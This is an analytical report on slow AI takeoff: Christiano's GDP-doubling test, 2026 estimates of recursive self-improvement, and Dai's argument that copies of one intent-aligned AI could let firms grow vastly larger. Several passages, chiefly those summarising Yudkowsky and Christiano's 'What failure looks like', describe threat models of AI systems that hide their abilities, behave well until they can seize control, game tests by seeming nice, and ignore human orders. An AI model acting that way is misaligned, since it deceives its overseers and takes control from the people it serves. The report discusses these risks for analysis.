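# Slow AI takeoff: the usual picture and the economic and competitive forces it leaves out

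## What counts as a slow takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a modest effect on the economy to transforming it. Writers on the future of AI have argued for nearly two decades about how long that period will last. Some expect a slow takeoff, which would show in the whole economy for years before growth became extreme. Others expect a fast one, with little or no economic warning. Writers usually picture a slow takeoff as having many rival firms and states, none of them dominant, and enough time to notice and correct mistakes. In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that this picture leaves out an important force, because AI workers could remove the internal frictions that keep firms from growing much larger. Judging this and several related arguments requires a fairly exact definition of "slow", because a takeoff that is slow in the technical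 sense is much faster than the everyday word suggests.

This report also uses five other terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good. A world is multipolar if it has several independent centres of power, none able to dictate to the rest. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

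The arrival of AGI is a poor marker for dating a takeoff. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold has any particular significance, and that reaching AGI would have no immediate impact on the world. Prominent commentators had already called OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI, which the essay attributes more to the vagueness of the term than to o3's abilities. Defining takeoff by economic output avoids this dispute because the definition depends only on AI's effect on the economy.

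### Christiano's test

Older uses of the term "slow takeoff" were loose. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasted months or years, and "fast" if it lasted minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

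In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more precise criterion in a post called "Takeoff speeds". A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years have to end before the one year begins. Otherwise every fast takeoff would count as slow, since a growing economy that doubles in a year has also at least doubled over the four years ending then. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. According to the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output currently doubles about every 25 years.

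| World output doubles in | Growth per year | Doublings per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present) | 2.8% | 0.04 |
| 8 years | 9% | 0.13 |
| 4 years | 19% | 0.25 |
| 2 years | 41% | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1 |

Even in the "slow" case, the world economy grows at about seven times its present rate during the four-year doubling, before growth speeds up further. The test requires no pause between the two doublings, so the one-year doubling could start the day after the four-year doubling ends, and output would quadruple in five years. On Bostrom's scale this is a moderate takeoff. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, reports that Christiano has compared it to the industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster.

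A takeoff could also fail the test even if AI improves gradually. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argued that AI could improve gradually for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, and then overtake everything else at once. GDP would then grow quickly even though the technology had improved slowly. Christiano answered with a toy model.

If AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total starts when AI output equals human output. With both at 100, the total goes from 200 to 400 over the next year. Four years earlier, AI output was a little over 1 and human output, growing at 3% a year, was about 89. The total more than doubled in those four years, from 90 to 200, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year,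 the one-year doubling starts sooner, when AI output is only half of human output. Over the preceding four years the total rose from about 89 to 150, which is less than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. The dividing line is roughly threefold growth in AI output a year.

When he proposed the test, Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30%. In this later discussion he put it at 40–50%, with almost all of that on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. His probability for the really abrupt scenarios had kept falling, to below 10%, so the increase doesn't mean he had adopted the opposing view.

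He also listed reasons the real world might depart from the toy model. People and AI systems will probably complement each other for a while, producing more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, and even modest complementarity slows a takeoff significantly. Computers take time to build, and doubling the number of researchers does not double research. But progress could also speed up earlier, because only a small minority of people work on AI research, while almost all AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress would start to speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, well before it did the work of billions.

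### Four questions inside one word

People who disagree about "slow takeoff" are often disagreeing about different things. Speed is the obvious one. Continuity is another, and it has to do with surprise: as CeSIA explains, a very fast takeoff can still follow a smooth and predictable curve, and a slow one can contain sudden breakthroughs. (The same chapter associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth and fast takeoff with growth whose rate keeps rising. That fits badly with Christiano's test. An economy growing exponentially at 19% would stay at 19% for ever and never double in a year, so his slow takeoff needs a rising growth rate too.)

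A slow takeoff can have one leading actor or several. CeSIA expects it to lean multipolar because followers have more time to catch up. But CeSIA also describes a leader whose extra computing power yields better systems, which attract more investment and help design better hardware, until rivals cannot match the leader. This loop doesn't require a fast takeoff. If world output doubled over four years while one company or government controlled most of it, the takeoff would still count as slow.

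The speed of a takeoff can be measured in calendar years or in doublings of economic output. At today's growth rate, a developer one year ahead of its rivals leads by a twenty-fifth of a doubling. If output doubled every four years, the same lead would be a quarter of a doubling, and if it doubled every year, a whole one. Someone may expect a takeoff that is slow in doublings, with plenty of economic development between the first warning and the last chance to act, but very fast in years. Which measure matters depends on the task. Safety research that AI systems help carry out might speed up along with the economy, while elections, court cases and treaties mostly run on the calendar.

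### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued for a fast takeoff against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. In 2021 he responded to Christiano's post, objecting first to its framing. Christiano had written that the slow view means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems would already have changed the world by the time powerful ones arrived. He described the fast view as predicting that economic growth would jump from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky rejected this description of his view. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI system killed everyone, without ever reaching 3,000%.

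Some of Yudkowsky's objections in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concern the use of GDP as a measure. Regulators can keep a working self-driving car off the road for years, but an AI could cause a catastrophe without their approval. A system that planned to act against people would also have reason to hide its abilities until it was strong enough, which would hold down growth until then. In either case, GDP would not track capability, even if Christiano were right that capability improves smoothly. Christiano's test has no good way to account for this, which is one reason to treat GDP as a poor guide to when people lose control.

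His other reasons concern AI itself. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but the first changed little while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Perhaps AI has a similar step. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so easy improvements were left unused, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness and would pick up such improvements as they appeared. The essay ends up giving the chimpanzee comparison little weight, which seems right.

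The remaining issue is feedback, meaning AI that improves AI. Christiano argued that any AI very good at improving itself would come after one that did it only passably. If some system could transform itself in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have done so first. Yudkowsky countered with the example of a nuclear pile, where a tiny difference in design can completely change the outcome. If each neutron releases on average 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it runs away. In 2021 the two could only trade intuitions about this, but economists have since tried to estimate the equivalent number for AI.

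### Where things stood in late 2026

Applied strictly, Christiano's test showed that takeoff had not yet begun, because AI's measured contribution to GDP was still small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a 0.8% gain in output over the next three years.

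Revenue gives an earlier signal. Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff would be very likely if AGI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI became transformative. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI. Axios (2026) relied on unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, and Reuters (2026) gave the rate for the end of July in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. If both figures are right, the two companies together were earning about $135 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of world output. Their combined revenue would have to grow about 75-fold to reach $10 trillion a year.

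How long that takes depends on the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year, with Anthropic as an outlier. At that pace the $135 billion would pass $10 trillion in about four years. But threefold is also the dividing line in Christiano's toy model, so the trend does not settle whether his test would come out slow or fast. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output, since users seem to get much more value from chatbots than they pay for.

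Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. As of September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So the pace picked up once and then held, whereas a runaway feedback loop would have kept speeding it up.

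Cunningham and colleagues use the same index to estimate the loop directly. In their analysis, AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute, if the product of three quantities exceeded 1. The first is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given capability, has roughly tripled each year. They assume research effort has too, which makes the return about 1. The second is how much efficiency raises capability, which is about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain. The third, and the hardest to measure, is how much one extra point raises the productivity of AI research. The product exceeds 1 only if this figure is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Based on reports from AI engineers, they roughly estimate that it has been 9% since coding agents arrived, which makes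 the product about 0.6.

This is evidence against a runaway loop in 2026, but it's thin. The paper cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for training at small scale, to tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate and changing nothing else lowers the bar from 15% to about 7%, which is already below the estimated 9%. The paper also suggests that the 9% has been rising. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August. Lines of code and dollars spent are both inputs, and neither measures how much research was produced. Still, two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that they could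 not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

In the simplest version of the model, crossing the line probably wouldn't look like Yudkowsky's nuclear pile at first. If the total strength of the feedback rose to 1.1 and stayed there, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would raise the growth rate of efficiency by only about a quarter. That favours Christiano, provided the feedback does not keep strengthening after it passes 1. It also means that people might not notice the crossing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a separate model, in which AI development can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and rising research difficulty can later end the self-amplification. An acceleration might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms, and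 perhaps at coding and mathematics, while the abilities that most of the economy needs improve no faster than before. Christiano's test would not detect such an acceleration for some time.

*Recursive Criticality* shows that when developers share their improvements, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single developer is. No one project would be at the centre of such a takeoff, at least while the sharing lasted.

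## The usual picture of a slow takeoff and its assumptions

Most writers on slow takeoff have imagined one with no single project at its centre. They disagree about why it would look like that and about whether it would go well. The familiar picture, with many rivals and time to fix mistakes, combines several accounts, and some of the reasons behind it are much better than others.

### Accounts in which slowness helps

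Cotton-Barratt and Ord made the shortest case for welcoming a slow takeoff in the mid-2010s, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They measured takeoff from the first AI of roughly human ability to the point where AI far exceeded people in almost every area or did almost all productive work. They considered a takeoff slow if this took years or decades.

Their argument is mostly about time. Safety researchers who work before AGI exists have to guess what form it will take, so much of their work may prove useless. Once they could see the real problem, their work might be several times more valuable. The public would see the problem too, and support for safety work might then match or exceed support for work on climate change, which could mean hundreds of times as much safety work as before.

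Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a briefer case for expecting many rivals. A commercial developer of AGI would probably license copies for various uses, and competitors would have time to catch up with their own versions. In the short term this would keep something close to the existing balance of power. It would also leave the world less exposed to a failure in any one system, including a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to. Cotton-Barratt and Ord did not think it clear that a multipolar world was better overall, but they were much surer that a slow takeoff was. They even suggested preferring AI modelled on the brain because its opacity might stop it from improving itself quickly, though they expected it to be harder to understand and control.

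The usual picture depends more than it seems to on AI developers licensing their technology. A company licenses a technology when other companies can make more money with it than the owner could. An AI developer today knows little about running a shipping line, so it sells its AI to companies that already run one. If it could staff a shipping line with its own AI workers, it might prefer to own one.

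In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler gave a technical reason to expect dispersal. He doubted that advanced AI would arrive as a single agent that rewrites itself. AI research consists of tasks, he argued, and as AI takes over more human tasks it will take over these too, without any one system having to do them all. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that do bounded jobs, including building new services. A translation service might draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry and history, but its job would still end when it had translated the text.

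In such a world every system has many peers, and Drexler found it hard to imagine more AI capability inside any one "box" than in the world outside. This leaves open who owns the systems, and one company could own ten thousand specialised services. Drexler recognised this, writing that automated research was compatible with strong as well as weak centralisation, and that fast-improving proprietary tools could open wide gaps between groups and concentrate capability in a leader. He also noted that size helps with learning, since a developer that pools data from a whole fleet of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day.

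Drexler was more confident that people would stay in charge. Missile defence and high-frequency trading reward speed, so competition will push those decisions onto machines, but strategy rewards quality more than speed. American officials have spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that allows for an immediate counterstrike. And if an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, so a leader gives up little by keeping the final choice. Drexler expected senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone forcibly removed them. This is a fairly good argument that leaders will keep control of their machines, provided the machines are honest advisers. He did not argue that the public will keep control of its leaders.

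Drexler reasoned that small failures come before large ones. Small aircraft crashed before large aircraft, and engineers ran low-power nuclear reactions before anyone set off a bomb. AI developers test their systems, track failures and investigate surprises, so by the time they build a very powerful system, they will know a great deal about how similar but weaker systems fail. They can also use AI systems to check one another.

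Many readers took Drexler to mean that developers would train a separate model for each task. Instead, a few companies now train very large general models and adapt them to thousands of tasks. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's later paper, extends the services view to these models and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. With that extension, his point about how AI systems fit together may well still hold. The case for dispersal is weaker, since services from many different sellers can now depend on the same few developers.

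The most influential recent account is "AI as Normal Technology", which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they grouped AI with electricity, the car and the internet. They expected its effects to unfold over decades. Change that slow might never count as a takeoff in Christiano's sense, even a slow one.

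Their main reason is that a technology has to pass through several stages before it changes an economy. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, gives an example of each. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Then individuals start making simple apps with it, and people and organisations adapt what they do only later. Progress in the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last one much. Narayanan also points to a big gap between models and products, so a model's high test score does not establish that the products built on it are useful. Meanwhile, he and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their work directing and supervising AI.

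The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* later restated the safety side of the framework in response to readers, Thompson among them, who found it useful on the economy but doubted it on safety. It answers misuse with resilience, meaning defences spread across society, rather than nonproliferation, which keeps powerful AI out of most people's hands. It calls nonproliferation brittle because that approach relies on a single chokepoint. But it warns that if governments don't invest heavily in resilience, they will have to fall back on extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. So even in the calmest of these accounts, time to adapt helps only if governments use it well.

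### Accounts in which slowness is not enough

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) starts from a different technology, computer emulations of particular human brains, or "ems". An em can do the mental work the original person could, and its owner can copy it cheaply. Skilled workers become so plentiful that competition pushes their wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. The economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary people can't compete for work and have to live off their investments, if they have any. The age might last only a year or two, though fast-running ems would experience it as far longer.

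People tend to group Hanson's account with slow takeoff because the whole economy grows together and no single project pulls far ahead. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which spread from one firm to the next. But an economy that doubles twelve times a year is growing fast by any standard. Power in Hanson's world stays dispersed among ems, but the outcome is disastrous for people without savings.

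Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways the world could go wrong if nobody works out how to make AI intent-aligned. Both assume that people have deployed AI fairly broadly, which he thought was less likely in a faster takeoff.

In the first part, the trouble is that trial and error works best for goals that someone can measure quickly. An AI can find out what gets Bob to vote for Alice by trying things on Bob. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was good. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue, and AI widens the gap. Companies eventually make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers only make them feel that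 their money is changing anything.

People notice some of this and patch it. After a while the system becomes too complicated for them to patch by reasoning, so they use trial and error for that too, with another measurable target. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Everyone does get richer for a while, which makes it hard to say that anything has gone wrong, and most people may never agree that it has.

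The second part concerns AI systems that want influence. Training favours whatever scores well, and an AI that wants influence has good reason to score well. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. It might happen often, because many different goals lead to seeking influence and few match what the developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to scheme. If training did produce influence-seekers, testing might not remove them, because a test for seeming nice rewards whatever is best at seeming nice.

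Such systems would be useful and harmless for as long as that helped them gain influence. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, some of them would fail, the disruption would make others fail, and at some point people could no longer recover. From then on, the influence-seeking systems would gain more by seizing control of the aftermath than by continuing to cooperate. People could also lose control quietly, as when a general gives an order and finds that the automated army ignores it.

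Drexler expects developers to learn from small failures. Christiano thinks they might fix small failures so promptly that they never get a medium-sized warning, and that these fixes might select for systems that hide their faults. Drexler's examples, such as aircraft, don't settle this, because an aircraft does not adjust its behaviour to what crash investigators look for, as an AI system might. Drexler's optimism seems reasonable if AI failures are mostly accidental, but much less so if some are strategic.

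### Six assumptions

Together, these accounts yield six assumptions behind the usual picture. The table shows where each author stands on each one. "In part" means that the author supports only half of the assumption.

| Assumption | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Drexler | Hanson | Christiano | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms stay near today's scale | Taken for granted | Taken for granted | Left open | Taken for granted | Taken for granted |
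| Rivals remain rivals | Taken for granted | Argued for | Taken for granted | Taken for granted | Taken for granted |
| Leads fade | Argued for | Left open | Argued for | Taken for granted | Taken for granted |
| Governments stay plural and answerable | In part | In part | Left open | Rejected | Taken for granted |
| People keep their share of wealth and influence | Left open | In part | Rejected | Rejected | Argued for |
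| There is time to notice and correct errors | Argued for | Argued for | Rejected | Rejected | Argued for |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect the balance of power to survive for a while, which supports the assumption of plural governments, but they don't discuss whether those governments would answer to anyone. Drexler expects leaders to keep their influence and says little about everyone else's wealth. His entry on rivalry rests on his argument that collusion between AI systems is fragile and that designers can disrupt it, which doesn't rule out mergers between companies.

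Only Narayanan and Kapoor hold all six assumptions, and even they list concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the dangers of AI. This comfortable picture is therefore less of a consensus than it looks. Hanson and Christiano both describe worlds with many independent actors in which most people still lose out, so anyone who assumes that a multipolar world is safe has to explain why both are wrong.

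The assumption about firms stands out because nobody in the table argues for it, even though quite a lot depends on it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's balance of power requires developers to sell AI to other companies instead of replacing them. Leads fade when rivals have the money to catch up. A government that depends on one company for most of its tax revenue and weapons will struggle to regulate it. And people's share of wealth depends partly on how many employers and investments they can choose from. Each of the other five assumptions could fail for its own reasons, but very large firms would weaken all five at once.

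### Dai's charge of neglect

A few months after Christiano's post, Wei Dai published *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, about how much firms could grow once all their AI workers shared one person's aims. He called this "an important consideration that is missing from many people's pictures" of a slow takeoff. He didn't say whose pictures he meant, so we can only check his claim against the accounts published at the time.

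The criticism applies well to those accounts. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave two reasons to expect several rivals but didn't consider whether the rivals might grow or combine. Drexler did consider centralisation, to his credit, but the causes he gave were faster research, better tools and pooled data, none of which makes a big company easier to manage. In Christiano's account, companies, investors, police and legislatures stop serving people, but their number stays about the same.

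Hanson came closest to anticipating Dai's argument, publishing most of its premises three years earlier. He expected most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, and he expected copies of the same person to form clans whose members trust one another. But he still pictured many clans and firms competing. His account is probably compatible with firms several times the size of today's, though not with a single firm that runs the whole economy.

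Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had written about the advantages of workers who share their goals before Dai did, so it was about right to say "many people's pictures" rather than "everyone's."

The omission was important because both of Christiano's failures result from people failing to make AI intent-aligned, whereas the companies Dai worries about grow because people succeed at it. A reader of "What failure looks like" could reasonably conclude that solving intent alignment would remove most of the danger from a slow takeoff, but if Dai is right, solving it would also create another danger.

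As of 2026, it is no longer fair to say that people ignore concentration of power. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to prevent it, and they object to treating AI as a looming superintelligence partly because the defences would themselves put control in a few hands. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also concede that they should have been clearer about using resilience against diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) includes two kinds of concentration among his five main worries about powerful AI. A dictator or rogue company might use it to seize power, and even peaceful use might radically concentrate wealth. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies in question, so this is hardly a fringe concern. The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" describes how people could lose influence bit by bit, without a coup.

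The complaint is still mostly fair if it's about Dai's mechanism, in which AI removes the frictions that stop companies from growing. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one model that can work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". But humans collaborate rather badly in large numbers. They compete for promotion, hide bad news and look after their own departments. If copies of one model did none of this, an organisation made of them could be much more effective than a country of equally clever people. Amodei's definition leaves out this advantage.

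Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, so even if AI does let them grow, it may take decades. This is a good reason to expect delay, but a weaker reason to expect firms to stay near their present size, because electricity and the car also took decades to spread, and the industries built on them came to include some of the largest companies in the world.

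Their proposal to prevent concentration partly by making powerful AI widely available also has a gap. Wide availability helps if one company would otherwise keep the best model to itself, but it helps much less if everyone has the same model and the biggest company gets more out of it because it has more data, more customers and no trouble managing a billion workers. Similarly, plenty of people can open an online shop today, but most still end up selling through Amazon.

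One exception to this neglect is "What fully automated firms will look like" (2025), in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why a company that can copy its best workers would ever buy anything from another company, and whether the first company able to copy them might take over the whole economy. Patel was asking almost exactly what Dai had asked, but he reached a much larger audience.

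## Why AI workers could let firms grow much larger

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked a version of Patel's question. If a firm can save money by organising work itself instead of buying it from others, why doesn't one big firm produce everything? He had first asked why firms exist at all. Economists of his day said that prices coordinate the economy, but inside a firm, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to. Coase's answer was that firms exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with a single one, in which the worker agrees to follow orders within certain limits.

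Organising work also has a cost, which Coase expected to rise as a firm grew. Each extra transaction becomes harder to organise, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to put people and materials. Good managers may also demand higher pay from a large firm, because they would rather run their own small business. So a firm grows until organising one more transaction costs it as much as buying on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise.

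Coase thought the telephone and the telegraph would tend to make firms larger, because they made it cheaper to manage people far away. But he noted in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of managing and the cost of using markets. If the telephone lowered the cost of using markets more, firms would shrink. AI could also shrink firms. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect AI agents to do market research and check prices on people's behalf, which would make markets much cheaper to use. An argument that AI will enlarge firms therefore has to show that AI lowers the cost of managing more than the cost of using markets.

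### How firms lose control as they grow

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, explained why the cost of organising might rise as a firm grows. One manager can supervise only so many people, so a larger firm needs more layers of management. Each handover between layers slightly distorts the instructions going down and the information coming up. Williamson drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed stories and pictures along a chain. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat.

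Williamson measured control by the fraction of a manager's intentions that a subordinate carries out. The losses compound with each handover. If each of four handovers preserves 90% of the intent, about 66% reaches the bottom, and if each preserves 99%, 96% does. In a 2002 doctoral thesis, Canbäck reported that no American business had more than ten levels of hierarchy. Ten levels means nine handovers, which would preserve 39% of the intent at 90% per handover and 91% at 99%.

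Suppose every manager supervises ten people. Adding a layer multiplies the workforce by ten, but if each handover preserves only 90% of useful output, output grows only ninefold and the labour cost per unit rises by 11%. At 99%, it rises by 1%. Now suppose that growing tenfold also cuts unit costs by 5% through economies of scale. Adding a layer would then raise total unit costs for the firm at 90% but lower them for the firm at 99%, which would keep adding layers for as long as the economies of scale lasted. A modest improvement in each handover could therefore let firms grow much larger.

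Disloyal employees make control loss worse, but loyal ones can also cause it by misunderstanding instructions. Williamson wrote that it would occur even if subordinates' aims perfectly matched those of their superiors, in a passage quoted in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015). Dai's argument is mainly about the losses that come from conflicting aims, so its strength depends heavily on what share of the total those losses make up.

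### Dai's argument, step by step

The argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* goes roughly like this:

1. Many industries have large economies of scale.
2. Coordination costs, which are what an organisation loses in getting its members to work together, rise faster than the number of people. At some point they cancel the economies of scale, and companies stop growing.
3. Most coordination costs arise because people have different values.
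4. Copies of one AGI that is intent-aligned to a single person would all have the same aims.
5. So a company whose workers were all such copies would avoid most coordination costs and could grow much larger.

Dai took this to its limit. Looking purely at output, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy.

Most of the economies of scale in the first step are familiar. Designing a computer chip costs the same whether the company sells a thousand or a billion, and a phone network becomes more useful as more people join. Dai's other example, the gain from merging monopolies in different industries, is less obvious.

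A group of ten people contains 45 pairs who might need to agree about something, and a group of a thousand contains 499,500. In a hierarchy, most of those pairs never have to talk, but each added layer weakens control of the firm.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. A department head who knows her project is failing has good reason to hide it, so headquarters pays auditors to find out. Employees spend time looking busy, and two departments that would both gain from a deal may never make it because neither trusts the other's figures. Economists call many of these losses agency costs, because they arise when workers and managers want different things from the owner. Dai's underlying point is that people with different values often can't get the truth from each other just by asking. If a monopolist knew exactly how much each customer valued its product, it could charge each of them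 a penny less and never lose a worthwhile sale. But customers won't say, because the answer would raise their price. Copies of one AGI working for the same person would have no reason to withhold anything from each other.

The fourth step requires the AI to be intent-aligned, but not to have an explicit mathematical goal. Even intent alignment is a lot to assume. Hadfield and Koh think designers could in principle build AI agents with no wish to shirk, but warn that nobody can yet be sure what such agents are optimising.

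All the copies also have to be trying to do what the *same* operator wants. If a company instead gives each manager an AI assistant that is intent-aligned to that manager, a manager who wants to hide bad news from headquarters has expert help, and agency costs might go up. So Dai's argument applies to AI that replaces employees, including most managers. It gives little reason to expect firms to grow much while AI only assists employees.

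Coase's footnote applies to AI, which can make searching and communicating cheaper both inside firms and between them. But separate firms have different interests, which gives them reason to mislead each other, while copies of the same AI inside one firm have no such reason. AI would therefore help firms more than markets, unless AI systems with different owners also found ways to trust each other.

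### The gain from merging two monopolies

Suppose a mill is the only producer of flour in a town and a bakery is the only seller of bread. Each loaf takes one unit of flour. If the price of bread is P, customers buy Q = 12 − P loaves. For simplicity, neither business has any costs other than the bakery's flour.

The mill charges the bakery a price w for each unit of flour. The bakery treats w as a cost and maximises (P − w)(12 − P), so it sets P = (12 + w)/2 and sells (12 − w)/2 loaves. The mill, knowing this, maximises w(12 − w)/2 and charges 6. The bakery then charges 9 and sells 3 loaves. The mill earns 18 and the bakery earns 9.

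If the two merge, the bakery gets flour at its true cost of zero. It maximises P(12 − P) by charging 6, and sells 6 loaves. In the table, buyers' surplus is what customers would have been willing to pay minus what they actually pay.

| | Price | Loaves sold | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monopolies | 9 | 3 | 27 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Merged monopoly | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
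| Price equal to cost | 0 | 12 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The merger raises profit by a third and quadruples the buyers' surplus, because buyers now pay one monopoly markup instead of two. But the merged price still exceeds cost by 6, so a quarter of the possible surplus is lost. Dai was right that a merged company can charge itself efficient prices, but it has no reason to offer them to its customers.

The example also depends on both businesses already being monopolies. If two bakeries had been competing on price, merging them would make bread more expensive.

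Separate firms can sometimes get the same gain by contract. For example, the mill could supply flour at cost for a fixed fee of 22, leaving the bakery with 14 and both better off than before. But the bakery knows more about its customers than the mill does, so it can argue for a lower fee by claiming that demand is weak. A merger avoids this haggling only if workers in the two halves of the merged company tell each other the truth. In human companies they often don't, and Dai expects AI workers to fix this problem.

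### Earlier versions and a later one

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) makes a similar argument about brain emulations, which Hanson calls ems. It uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could work in ways that self-interested workers would refuse. Its managers could save a worker's state at a moment of peak alertness, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might make workers several times more productive at jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also try different training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the copies that learned best.

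Managers could check loyalty in a similar way, by putting a saved emulation through exhaustive psychological tests. The results would apply to every fresh copy. Copies might develop their own values as they gained experience, but the group could replace each one before its values had changed much. Shulman expected competition to favour these groups strongly. If competition pushed wages as low as Hanson expected, even a modest advantage in productivity would let a superorganism outbid everyone else for computers.

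Dai remembered this paper only after publishing his post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. In the comments, he suggested that companies of AGIs could grow larger than companies of emulations. The best engineer and the best accountant are usually different people, so a company of emulations has to choose between using the best person for each job and having everyone share the same values. Copies of one AGI could perhaps specialise and still share the same values.

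Another commenter found much of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that bureaucracy and agency problems counteract economies of scale in human organisations, and that an AI system could avoid many of these problems because its parts need not have preferences of their own. He was mostly thinking about a single leading AI project, whose "perfectly loyal parts" would help it keep secrets because rivals would have no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe. Dai applied the same idea to ordinary companies in a world without such a project, which makes it relevant to a slow takeoff.

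In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, its chief executive. The copies could review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, and a central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what they all learned. Coase's limits look much less severe for a company like this, because whoever runs it no longer runs out of attention, or at least can buy more of it as computing power.

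A company could also copy a whole team that works well together, or even a whole organisation. Patel cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people. When a human company opens its hundredth branch, the new staff have to learn how the good branches work, and some never do, whereas an AI company could open its hundredth branch with the same skills and habits as its best one. This is a separate reason to expect large firms, and it would apply even if human workers were perfectly loyal.

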